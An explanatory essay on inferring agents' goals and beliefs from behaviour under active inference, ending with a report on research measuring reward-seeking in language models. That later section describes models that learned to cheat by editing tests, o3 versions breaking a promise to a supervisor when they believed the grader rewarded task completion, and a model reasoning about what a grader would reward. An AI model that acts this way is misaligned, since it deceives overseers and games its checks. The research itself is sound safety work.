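Suppose a robot's surroundings can follow four equally likely paths. On three of them a faulty wheel carries the robot into the left arm, and on the fourth it reaches the cue. Given that the robot enters the left arm, each of the three paths has a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/4, so the remaining term, the risk, is ln(4/3) = 0.288. Given that it reaches the cue, the fourth path has a probability of 1 instead of 1/4, so the risk is ln 4 = 1.386. The left arm scores better only because the robot ends up there more often.

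The robot's "preferences" in this sense are an average of its predictions, weighted by how likely it is to take each action. They are the probabilities of what will happen to the whole system, and the robot need not store them anywhere. Da Costa and colleagues state that they do not consider the agent's representations. Their assumptions also don't require goals, so both a clockwork toy and a person could satisfy them.

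Preferences derived this way differ from those a designer writes in a table. Agent A's table gives cheese a probability of 0.6. With a perfect cue and two moves, A goes to the cue and then always gets the cheese, so the derivation would set its preference for cheese on the second move to 1. Da Costa and colleagues claim that all differences in behaviour are explicit in the world model. This is true of the derivation almost by definition, because P already contains the probabilities of the agent's actions, but the derivation gives no reason to expect the same of an agent whose preferences a designer chose.

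### Different goals behind the same moves

Even when one model fits the behaviour, others usually fit too. Da Costa and colleagues give an example in their T-maze with the $1,000 gain and loss and no traps. They compare their active inference agent with one that maximises expected reward and, on its first move, counts only the immediate reward. For that agent, staying in the middle, visiting the cue and entering an arm are all worth 0 on average, so it chooses at random.

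They then change two scores, setting the middle to −1 and the loss to −1,001. An arm is now worth −0.5 on average and the cue is still worth 0, so the reward maximiser visits the cue and then collects the money. These are the same moves they report for their active inference agent.

A third agent can also go to the cue first, without a penalty for the middle. Suppose it too scores the loss at −1,001 but adds up the rewards of both moves. Visiting the cue first is then worth 1,000 in total, and entering an arm first is worth 999.5. The third agent goes to the cue because it will use the information, while the first reward maximiser goes there because it dislikes the alternatives. Agent A from the earlier examples would also go there, because it values information in itself and dislikes the gamble.

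An experimenter could tell the short-sighted reward maximiser from the other two agents by making the arrow random. The reward maximiser would still go to the cue, where it avoids both penalties, while the other two would enter an arm. To tell those two apart, the experimenter could make the arrow informative again and allow only one move. Agent A would still go to the cue, although it could never use what it learned there, while the planner would be indifferent between the cue and the middle.

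Da Costa and colleagues use the comparison to argue against adjusting rewards by hand, since nobody can say whether the loss should be −1,001 or −1,005. They note that the two values lead to the same behaviour in this maze but could lead to different behaviour in a more complex one. An observer therefore couldn't tell which value the agent has, however long they watched it in this maze.

Some ambiguity would remain after any number of experiments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who knows a person's environment and can predict the person's every action. The observer wants to divide the behaviour into a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a *planner*, which turns those goals into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour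 and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Their one-line proof is to define a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour.

They give three such pairs that fit any behaviour whatever:

- a person who has no goals and a planner that simply produces the observed actions;
- a person whose only goal is to take exactly those actions, with a planner that always takes the most rewarding one;
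- a person whose only goal is to avoid those actions, with a planner that always takes the least rewarding one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account would favour these three pairs over a realistic one. A program can build all three from the behaviour with a few extra lines, whereas a realistic account of human goals and biases is long. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the realistic account also produces another account that is about as simple. In the maze, an agent that follows a reliable arrow may want cheese and choose well, or want shocks and choose as badly as possible. The argument from simplicity is less rigorous than the first result because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the goals that observation cannot supply.

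Active inference supplies such an assumption, since it requires the agent to favour policies with low expected free energy. This rules out the agent that wants shocks and chooses badly. But the observer brings in this assumption, and it doesn't specify the horizon, the policy precision or how beliefs are approximated.

Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes an agent that needs to succeed only once. After its first step, the agent is in environment X with probability 0.9 and in environment Y otherwise, and it can be in X only if it has already succeeded. It cannot tell the two apart. Succeeding after that step requires action A in X and action B in Y. The best choice is always B, because the agent's actions in X no longer matter. An observer who thought that the agent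 wanted as many successes as possible would conclude that it believed it was in Y, a belief that would be wrong nine times out of ten.

### When a fitted model explains something

McGregor and colleagues also show that any system's behaviour, meaning how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, is optimal for some goal in some environment. For a system that doesn't act at random, they construct an environment in which behaving any differently would permanently remove all chance of success. For a system that does act at random, there is always an environment in which its actions make no difference to its success.

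They call this a kind of "no-go theorem", because behaviour alone cannot show that a system is an agent. They also doubt that anyone would learn much from the belief they construct. It contains a separate instruction for every situation, so an observer can write it down only after finding out what the system does in each one. The belief therefore restates the behaviour and predicts nothing new.

Friston raises the same worry about psychiatry, where researchers summarise a patient's behaviour by the model that best accounts for it. He concedes that one could read the complete class theorem as permitting Bayesian "just so" stories, explanations made up afterwards to fit whatever happened. He replies that the theorem has a more practical meaning. A patient's prior beliefs can fully characterise the patient, so researchers should try to infer which generative model the patient uses. Elsewhere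 in the review, he stresses that they can compare the evidence for different models, and that the model with the most evidence should also best predict the patient's future behaviour.

The part of this answer about comparing models is good, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. The theorem guarantees that some prior fits, but many may fit equally well. For example, a patient who always went left in the maze could have any prior from 0.8 to 1. The model with the most evidence is only the best of those compared, so it may still predict badly.

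A fitted model can become an explanation if it correctly predicts behaviour in a new situation. Suppose two patients always go left after one look at the worn cue, but one has a prior of 0.9 for the left and the other has a prior of 0.99. Now let them look several times, with every arrow pointing right. Each arrow divides the odds of "left" by four. The first patient starts at 9 to 1 and should switch after two arrows, while the second starts at 99 to 1 and should switch only after four. If a model fitted to a patient's other choices correctly predicted the switch, that would count in the model's favour. McGregor and colleagues' all-purpose belief could not have predicted the switch.

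### Beliefs in the system or in the description

Philosophers disagree about what it means for something to have a generative model. Realists think that parts of the system encode probabilities and that its processes update them. Instrumentalists think the model is a tool that an observer uses to predict the system's behaviour, and that it can be useful even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it.

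Friston writes as a realist about the brain, asserting that neuronal dynamics "just are a process of inference". McGregor and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that treating something as having beliefs and desires is a stance an observer may take. They apply this even to a thermostat, which behaves in some ways as if it wanted the room to be warm. They leave open whether a "true" agent needs anything more. They note that work on the free energy principle tends to look for one privileged set of beliefs, connected to the system's real environment, whereas they allow every set that fits.

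Realism is easy to defend for an agent whose preferences are written in tables, because the program reads them whenever it scores a move. Da Costa and colleagues' derivation cannot support realism about anything, because it leaves out the agent's representations. The derivation may still describe an agent's behaviour accurately, but an engineer who learns from it that a robot "prefers" the left arm has not found anything to repair and may overlook a faulty wheel.

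Between these cases are systems whose inner workings are known but not labelled. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the technical companion to McGregor and colleagues' paper, considers only outward behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead assume that the observer knows the system's internal states and how they change. The observer can then interpret the system as solving a POMDP with rewards if two conditions hold. First, there must be a map from internal states to beliefs such that, whenever an input changes the internal state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives. Second, the system must always output the action that is optimal for its current belief.

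These conditions require only that the system be consistent. The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need not exist in the world, so a system can meet the conditions even if its model is completely wrong. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with the early literature on the free energy principle, which derived the model from the system's actual environment, so the two could not differ.

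Biehl and Virgo's worked example is a machine built from a decision problem (a POMDP) in a 1978 paper by E. J. Sondik. Its internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, and it outputs action 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If *m* is 0 and the machine receives input 1, its update formula gives a new state of 15/20 − 1/2 = 0.25. Biehl and Virgo read *m* as the probability that a hidden state has the value 1 rather than 2. On this reading, the machine starts out certain that the value is 2. In the POMDP, action 1 then makes both values equally likely, and input 1 has a probability of 0.2 if the value is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. Bayes' rule gives 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which matches the machine's new state. A carelessly chosen map from machine states to beliefs would fail this test, so passing it gives some support to reading *m* as a belief.

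It gives less support to claims about the machine's goal. The rewards that Biehl and Virgo print seem to have the wrong sign. When *m* is 1, the machine takes an action worth 0 over one worth 4, and later rewards cannot make up the difference. The numbers fit if they are costs, as the title of Sondik's paper suggests. But someone who trusted the printed table could describe the machine as choosing badly on purpose, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs. *m* could still be read as a belief, because the rewards play no part in the updates, but what goal we attribute to the machine depends on assuming that it acts optimally.

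Trivial interpretations also remain possible. For example, a model may have only one hidden state, so the machine is always certain of it. Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so it does not cover agents that update their beliefs only approximately, as many active inference agents do.

### Neural networks read as active inference agents

Isomura and colleagues accept that the complete class theorem does not determine what form the model takes, so they work out the specific model for one class of neural networks. These networks have a middle layer whose neurons also feed back to one another and an output layer that chooses actions. For their result, the researchers need to assume that the network's activity and the changes in its connections both reduce the same cost function, that each neuron passes the sum of its inputs through an S-shaped function (the *sigmoid*),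 and that a later signal, like dopamine in the brain, controls how the connections to the output layer change.

Under these assumptions, the network's cost function matches the variational free energy of a particular POMDP term by term, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible over time. Activity in the middle layer corresponds to beliefs about hidden states, and activity in the output layer to beliefs about which decision to make. The connection strengths correspond to the likelihood, the transitions and a learned mapping from states to decisions. Isomura and colleagues call this mapping C, although C usually stands for preferences. The neurons' firing thresholds correspond to the priors D and E.

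The match arises because adding up inputs and applying a sigmoid is one way to carry out Bayes' rule. Suppose a simplified neuron stands for "cheese on the right". A right-pointing arrow from the worn cue contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, and a prior of 0.9 for the right contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 through the threshold. The sigmoid of their sum, 3.583, is 0.973. Bayes' rule gives the same value, 0.72 / 0.74.

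Isomura and colleagues tested the correspondence on simulated networks that had to cross a maze from left to right within 20,000 time steps. Each network received the 11 × 11 cells around it as input and chose among 256 sequences of four moves. The delayed signal strengthened recent choices if the network had moved right and weakened them if it had not. Networks whose thresholds gave a higher prior to moving right did better at first, but later they kept favouring the right even when approaching a wall.

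The researchers then estimated these priors from the networks' activity in ten mazes and built copies with the estimated values. As the copies learned in new random mazes, their failure rates closely followed those of the originals. This makes the account more than an after-the-fact explanation, because the estimated priors predicted learning that the researchers had not yet observed. However, the networks were built to meet the assumptions, so the test shows only that the method works when the assumptions are true. Isomura and colleagues leave tests on living neurons to future work.

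This reading leaves gaps in the explanation of why such a network acted. The network draws each decision from a mapping that it learned by reinforcing or weakening past choices, rather than comparing predicted futures with preferred ones, so there are no policy scores to subtract from one another. Its preferences are implicit in the delayed signal, which the researchers designed and which, in their mathematics, can be almost any function. The hidden states were easy to name in the simulations because each was a visible cell of the maze. If a network had learned its own hidden states, the correspondence would show that a neuron's activity was a belief, but not what the belief was about.

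The result also depends on the sigmoid activation function. For networks with other activation functions, Isomura and colleagues rely on the complete class theorem, which guarantees that a suitable model exists but gives no method for finding it.

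## Estimating an agent's models from its choices

Reading (c) of the claim, that an agent's model can be recovered from its behaviour, is false without restrictions, because many combinations of goals, beliefs and planners fit any record of behaviour. Researchers who have only a subject's choices therefore assume most of the model, estimate the few remaining parameters, and choose a task in which the subject's choices depend on those parameters.

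Psychiatric researchers call this *computational phenotyping*, which means describing an individual by the model parameters that best explain their choices. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) works through the whole procedure with simulated subjects.

### Fitting a model step by step

The procedure requires two models. The subject has a model of the task, and the researcher has a model of the subject, which includes the subject's model of the task.

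The researcher begins by writing down the subject's model. Schwartenbeck and Friston use a T-maze like that of agents A, B and C, with eight hidden states, traps and a cue. The subject has two moves per trial and can make seven different observations. The logarithms of its preferences are 4 for a reward, −4 for an arm without one and 0 for everything else. The researchers leave two parameters to be estimated: the strength of these preferences and β, which determines the policy precision the subject expects. In this version the agent adjusts its precision as it goes along, and a larger β means a lower expected precision. In their view, the tables are easy to fill in, but it is hard to decide which hidden states the task contains.

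Next, the researcher gives the model the observations that the subject received and records the probability it assigns to each move the subject made. For example, agent B samples its moves at a precision of 8. On each trial in the maze with four moves, it enters each of the left and right arms with probability 0.474 and goes to the cue with probability 0.051. The probability that it chooses the left arm, the cue and the right arm on three successive trials is therefore 0.474 × 0.051 × 0.474, or about 0.011. For agent C the probability is 0.0027, so these three choices are about four times as probable under B as under C.

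Fitting means doing this for many parameter values and using Bayes' rule to combine the results with the researcher's prior. Schwartenbeck and Friston give each parameter a default value and allow it to vary on a logarithmic scale with a variance of 1/16, so before seeing any choices, they expect a parameter to lie within about 28% of its default in two cases out of three. Such a prior pulls the estimates towards the defaults, which protects against reading too much into a few odd choices but makes unusual subjects look more ordinary than they are.

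The researcher can then compare whole models, such as one in which the subject infers its own precision and one in which precision is fixed, by their *evidence*. A model's evidence is the probability it gives to the subject's choices, averaged over all the parameter values that the prior allows. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible patterns of choice, so extra parameters raise its evidence only if they improve the fit enough. The average is usually too hard to compute exactly, so Schwartenbeck and Friston approximate it with variational free energy, the same quantity that their subjects minimise to form beliefs about the maze.

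Finally, *parameter recovery* tests the fitting method. The researcher simulates choices from known parameters, fits the model to them, and checks whether the fit recovers the known values. Schwartenbeck and Friston simulated 128 trials for one subject and recovered both parameters, though the estimates were slightly too close to the defaults. They then simulated two groups of eight, representing patients and healthy controls. β differed by a quarter between the groups and varied within each group with a standard deviation of 0.135.

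The fits recovered the difference of a quarter, and the two groups' estimates differed clearly (t = 6.627, p < 0.001). The two models that included a group difference received nearly all the probability. When the researchers repeated the simulation without a difference, the model with no group effects received a probability of about 0.7, and the models with a difference received less than 0.1. This comparison gave evidence that there was no difference, whereas an ordinary t-test could only have failed to find one. In another test, the researchers left out one subject at a time and predicted its group from the others with high accuracy.

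This was an easy test because the difference between the groups was nearly twice the spread within them, and the program that generated the choices also supplied the model fitted to them. The test shows that the method can find a difference when its assumptions are true.

A model may fit an agent's choices well even if its assumptions are false. Agent B goes to the cue when it plans two steps ahead and allows for what it will learn. Suppose a researcher watches B's first moves but assumes that it plans only one step ahead. Preferences like those of the cautious agent A would explain the visits, so the researcher would conclude that B is more averse to shocks than it is. Schwartenbeck and Friston's claim that prior beliefs are the only thing one can infer about a subject under active inference therefore holds only if one already knows how the subject plans and computes.

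### Telling agent B from agent C

*Identifiability* concerns whether the available data could single out one model among its rivals. For example, agents B and C both gamble on an arm, B because its preferences favour the gamble and C because it believes that the cue is nearly useless. If both always take the move with the best score, each enters an arm on every trial, and we cannot tell them apart in this maze however many trials we observe.

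Sampling makes it slightly easier to tell B and C apart. At a precision of 8, B enters an arm 95% of the time and C 98%. Each entry favours C by a factor of only 1.03, so it would take almost a hundred in a row to favour C by twenty to one.

It is much quicker to change the task. Suppose the experimenter removes the arms, so that the agent can only go to the cue or stay. Both moves bring a neutral outcome, so the preferences cancel and only the information gain matters:

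P(cue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × information gain))

B expects the cue to provide 0.693 nats of information and visits it 99.6% of the time. C expects only 0.020 nats and visits it 54% of the time. A single decision to stay is therefore 118 times as likely from C as from B, while five visits in a row are 21 times as likely from B as from C.

The same formula can be used to estimate what the agent believes about the cue from its choices. If an agent with a precision of 8 goes to the cue on 11 of 20 trials, the best-fitting reliability is 0.61, close to C's true value of 0.6. But these choices would be only about five times less probable with a reliability of 0.75, so the estimate from 20 trials is still quite uncertain. A reliability of 0.39 fits as well as 0.61, because cues with these reliabilities are equally informative. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to put the arms back and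 see which one the agent enters after reading the arrow.

Interpreting the cue-or-stay test also requires knowing the agent's precision. An agent that trusts the cue completely but has a precision of 0.23 would visit it 54% of the time too. The experimenter can find the precision by switching to a cue that the agent knows to be perfect. The information gain is then 0.693 for any agent that starts at fifty-fifty, so the experimenter can calculate the precision from how often the agent visits the cue. This works because active inference gives information a fixed value. In a model where an agent samples its moves according to expected reward alone, doubling every reward and halving the precision leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so no experiment could distinguish larger rewards from higher precision.

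None of this reveals the agent's preferences about cheese and shocks. To measure them, the experimenter can let the agent choose between entering one arm and staying where it is, and announce after either choice which side the cheese was on. If the agent expects the announcement, both options are equally informative, and its choice depends only on its preferences.

| Moves on offer (precision 8) | What the experimenter counts | B | C |
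|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, either arm, stay | Entering an arm | 95% | 98% |
| Cue or stay | Going to the cue | 99.6% | 54% |
| One arm or stay, side announced afterwards | Entering the arm | 90% | 16% |

An experiment meant to recover both models has to vary beliefs and incentives separately, and running the original maze for longer is a poor substitute for this. The cue-or-stay test keeps the incentives equal so that we can infer the agent's belief from its choice, while the announcement keeps the information equal so that we can infer its preferences.

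### Parameters that hide behind each other

The same problem has come up with more realistic models. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) models a person who aims at a target, for example by throwing a bean bag. The person sees the distance with some noise, combines it with a prior about likely distances, picks the throw with the lowest expected cost, and executes it imperfectly. This actor has a prior, a likelihood and a goal, so fitting it raises similar questions, even though it does not minimise expected free energy. For most cost functions the best throw is slow to compute, so Straub and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it and used the network in their fits.

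In tests on simulated people with known parameters and 60 trials each, the fits could not recover the uncertainty of the prior and the uncertainty of the senses separately. Only the ratio of the two clearly affected behaviour, because it determines how much the person trusts the prior over the senses.

Their exact solution for a squared-error cost shows why. On a logarithmic scale, the responses form a straight line with some scatter, so the data provide only three numbers: the line's slope, its height and the amount of scatter. The model has four unknowns: the centre and width of the prior, the sensory noise and the motor noise. For example, a person with a prior centred on 1.50, a prior uncertainty of 0.15, sensory noise of 0.20 and motor noise of 0.10 would produce the same distribution of responses as a person with values of about 1.48, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.08. More throws would not help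 tell them apart. Straub and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the sensory noise at its true value. With a real person, researchers would first have to measure it in a separate test of perception.

The effects of beliefs and goals were also hard to separate. A person may throw short because they believe that targets tend to be close, or because they dislike overshooting. In one simulation, the penalty for overshooting was about two and a half times the penalty for undershooting by the same distance. The fit could not determine how much of the shortfall came from this difference in penalties and how much from the prior. Across 100 simulated datasets, fixing either one at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

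Straub and colleagues then showed how a better experiment can separate the effect of the prior from that of the preference for saving effort. They simulated a person who throws short partly to save effort, and made the target easy to see on 45 trials and hard to see on another 45. The prior has a weight of 20% in the person's estimate of the distance when the target is easy to see, and 50% when it is hard to see. The preference for saving effort shortens the throw by the same proportion in both conditions, so a change between conditions has to come from the prior. The fit recovered both parameters with good precision, whereas 90 trials at a single level of visibility left them more uncertain and harder to tell apart.

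Real data can be just as ambiguous. For one person who had to reproduce forces on a handle, Straub and colleagues got very different estimates of the prior depending on which cost function they assumed. For another person, who slid a virtual puck to a target, they could not determine which cost function fitted best.

*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) reports a recovery test for active inference agents. The simulated agent chooses between two slot-machine arms and can also ask for a hint, which is right 85% of the time. In a stable context, the better arm pays 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. In a volatile context, the figures are 70% and 30%, and the arms swap roles every ten trials. The agent has to infer the context from its rewards. For each context it has a "profile", a set of value settings that includes its habits and policy precision,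 and it mixes the two profiles according to how probable it considers each context.

Poschl had to restrict the model to make its parameters recoverable. Adding the same amount to the logarithm of every preference changes nothing, so the study centred these logarithms on zero, and it did the same with the habits. It also treated the A, B and D tables as known, which left four parameters to estimate. These were the two precisions and two factors that scale the habits, and the program tried 108 combinations of their values.

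Each simulated agent made 400 choices in each of five runs. The fits identified the kind of agent well when it had profiles. On a score that combines prediction error with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better, the correct model received 72.8 and two simpler ones received 161.7 and 180.7. But the fits misidentified one of the simpler agents, whose precision fell when it was uncertain about the arms. On that agent's choices, a model with constant precision scored 10.1 and the correct model scored 17.4.

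The fits did not recover the agent's true parameters. Its precisions were 2 in the volatile context and 4 in the stable one, but in the run that Poschl reports in detail, all five fits returned 5 for both. The program could choose only 1, 2.5 or 5, so it could not return the exact values, but 2.5 and 5 would have been close. The fits also estimated the agent's habit of asking for hints at twice its true strength, giving 6 and 1 in the two contexts instead of 3 and 0.5. The ratio of six to one was correct only because Poschl had set it by hand and a single factor scaled both values. The remaining factor apparently multiplied habits that were zero, in which case no data could have revealed its value.

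The simulated agent adapted to its context through both its habits and its precision, but all five fits missed the role of precision. Poschl takes the agreement between the fits as strong evidence of recoverability within the chosen grid, and concludes that the agent adapts through its habits rather than its precision. However, any two of the fits shared three quarters of their data, so one would expect them to agree. Anyone who applied this method to a patient would get a stable estimate of precision with little apparent uncertainty and no sign that it was wrong.

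### Recovering the beliefs of a forager and of human viewers

The results are better when the data are rich and the researcher knows what the subject observed. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal acts sensibly given its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world, and try to recover that model along with the animal's rewards and costs. They tested the method on a simulated forager with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light is an unreliable sign of whether there is any. The forager can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle.

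The forager had wrong beliefs about all of this. In the first box, for example, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the forager assumed 0.20 and 0.10. To the forager, a piece of food was worth 1, while pressing a button subtracted 0.3 and each step of travel subtracted 0.2. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps of its observations and actions. Their program alternated between estimating what the forager believed at each moment, given the current guess at its parameters, and improving that guess.

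The estimated beliefs about the boxes closely followed the true ones over time. A new forager built from the estimated parameters also behaved like the original. It chose each action about as often, spent similar amounts of time at each place and waited about as long between presses.

The separate parameters were less accurate. The fitted forager was more optimistic about food than the original, but a higher penalty for pressing the button offset this, so it didn't press too often. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. The direction of the errors is still informative, because optimism makes the forager press more and a dislike of pressing makes it press less. A researcher could safely use this fit to predict the forager's behaviour. To find out how much the forager dislikes pressing the button, the researcher should first run trials in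 which it can see the food, so that its beliefs about hidden food no longer matter.

Nobody knows a human subject's true parameters, so researchers have to judge a fit by other means. In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018) tracked people's eyes as they explored a grid of four hidden pictures, each of which appeared only when the person looked at its square. The person had to decide whether the scene meant "flee", "feed" or "wait" based on the arrangement of a bird, a cat and some seed. For example, a bird next to a cat meant "flee".

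The researchers fitted active inference models with and without a value for information, and found substantial evidence that people look where they expect to learn most. But no model explained the eye movements well without fixed habits, such as scanning from left to right as in reading. The researchers therefore added each person's most frequent scanning pattern as a ninth policy and estimated how strongly the person favoured it. This strength belongs in the E table, so estimating only a prediction model and a preference model would have misdescribed these people.

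Mirza and colleagues then related the estimated priors to performance. People who relied less on the fixed pattern were consistently better at categorising the scenes, and the estimated priors about speed and accuracy changed as people gained experience. The estimates are therefore not arbitrary, but they came from the same task as the performance scores, so the study does not establish that they would predict how a person explores anything else.

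### Setting a language model's beliefs

Language models have no preference table, and after reinforcement learning, even their developers may not know what the models have learned to pursue. During this training, an automated *grader* scores the model's outputs. A model that pursues a high score and one that pursues what the user wants behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to tell them apart. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

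Many pairs of goals and beliefs could explain the same choice, so the researchers set the belief themselves. They teach the model that the grader wants one thing and the user wants the opposite. Serving the grader then requires a different action from serving the user, so the model's choice shows which one it serves.

Their simplest tests concern programming style. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, and neither is more correct. The researchers wrote descriptions of a world in which, for example, the grader rewards comprehensions. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and the researchers then trained the model under test on them. The documents described only what the grader and others prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model had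 no described behaviour to copy.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier but less reliable, because a capable model may recognise a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes a case in which a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. An observer who saw only the model's choice would have misjudged its goal.

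Setting a single belief was not enough either. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law requires comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions to please the leadership. In the same way, a model might infer from the grader's taste what users want. The researchers therefore set two opposed beliefs at once, and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped:

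gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the user wants loops − rate when the grader wants loops and the user wants comprehensions

If a model uses comprehensions 80% of the time regardless of what it believes, its gap is zero, so a habit does not count as reward-seeking. The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows the user.

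To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. This is a recovery test like Schwartenbeck and Friston's, but for goals instead of parameters. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means the test did not fully succeed.

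A second check used models that Redwood Research, a separate organisation, had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

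The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three features of programming style, six pairings of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late version, whether the grader was paired with the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Pairings without the grader changed much less, which makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents taught them.

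The researchers then tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
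|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Testing the late version with only the second belief would have made it look far more honest than the early one. The comparison shows that the late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The pattern also appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators.

These conclusions assume that the documents changed the intended beliefs and little else. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare how the models handled unrelated tasks before and after this extra training. In some settings the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small gap can mean either that a model does not seek reward or that it did not adopt the belief. Differences in how convincing the documents were could also favour one authority over another, though they can't easily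 explain a change between versions of o3 that received the same documents. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run.

The method also leaves part of the goal unidentified. A model would side with the grader whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or sought it so that its developers would not modify it. Separating these goals would take another pair of opposed beliefs, for example that the grader's verdict will or will not affect the model's future training.

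## Models that are learned instead of written by hand

Albarracin and colleagues' argument for transparency depends on the labels in a generative model. These labels are easy to trust in the T-maze because the designer named every state.

The agent never uses the names of the states. If someone swapped "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right" in the program's comments without changing the numbers, the agent would make the same moves, but every explanation that mentioned the cheese would be wrong. The name "cheese on the right" is correct only because the A table assigns this state cheese in the right arm and shock in the left, and the real maze works the same way. The designer of a hand-written model makes sure of this while filling in the table. If the agent fills in the table or invents the states, someone has to check the names afterwards.

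How hard it is to explain an agent's behaviour through a learned model depends on what the agent learns. Some agents learn only the probabilities in tables that a designer has laid out and named. Others also learn which states the model should include. In a third group, neural networks replace the tables.

### Learning the probabilities

Agents with discrete states learn A and B by counting. Suppose the maze agent starts with a count of 8 for arrows that pointed to the cheese and 2 for arrows that did not. It estimates the cue's reliability as 8/10, or 0.8. If it follows an arrow and finds the cheese, it adds 1 to the first count, and the estimate rises to 9/11, or about 0.82. If it sees an arrow but never finds out where the cheese was, it splits the new count according to its belief, adding 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. It can learn B by counting how often each action led from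 one state to another.

With a learned model, an inspector can read everything a hand-written table would provide and also see how much evidence supports each probability. Counts of 8 and 2 give the same estimated reliability, 0.8, as counts of 800 and 200, but one more wrong arrow lowers the first estimate to 0.73 and hardly changes the second.

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that choose whether to update the counts in their tables after each experience. They favour updates that make their states more informative about their observations, or that bring their expected observations closer to their preferences, so experiences that do neither may not be counted.

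Preferences can change through learning too. In *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference*, simulated firms decide how much to produce. Their A and B tables are written by hand, and the paper calls the choice of states and actions subjective. But a separate learning program estimates the market price at every step, and each firm multiplies that price by the number of items sold to set its preference for each level of sales. The program also estimates the most that customers would pay. If this estimate changes enough, the firm recalculates the part of B that predicts its stock. An inspector can look up how strongly a firm prefers to sell five items, but to explain that number they would have to examine the learning program, which is outside the generative model.

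### Learning which states there are

Friston and colleagues let an agent build its whole model of a small arcade game. A ball bounces around a screen of 12 by 9 pixels, and the agent moves a paddle to hit it towards rows of targets. Only the central targets bring a reward. The agent takes a loss if it misses the ball or, in most cases, if a bomb lands on the paddle. The agent receives 111 streams of data: the 108 pixels, the rewards, the losses and the paddle's position.

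The agent first moved the paddle at random for 10,000 frames and grouped the data streams that varied together. It then played more random games, kept only those that contained a reward, and added a new state for each combination of data it had not encountered before. After each game, it discarded states more than 32 steps from a rewarded state, along with transitions to losses. After about 170 games it had over 2,000 states, which pruning reduced to 986. The agent then chose its own moves and learned from the results. Over 50 games the number of states grew to 1,037, and from the first game on, the agent collected the maximum of 11 rewards without a loss.

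These states have no names, but before any merging, each stands for a particular short sequence of frames, so an inspector can print the frames to see what it represents. The transitions are harder to interpret. The game allows 258,552 of them, but the agent needs only about 1,000 to play expertly. A transition missing from the model may be impossible, the agent may never have encountered it, or the agent may have removed it because it led to a loss. Someone who read the transition table as a forecast could conclude that the paddle almost never misses the ball. Unlike in the T-maze, the agent's preference for avoiding losses has shaped its predictions, so an inspector can't read the two separately.

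Heins and colleagues (2025) tested AXIOM, a larger system of this kind, on ten simple video games. It learns four sets of components from the pixels: individual objects, types of object, patterns of motion such as falling or bouncing, and situations in which objects affect one another. When no existing component explains a new piece of data well enough, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames it tries to merge pairs of situations, and keeps each merger that lowers expected free energy.

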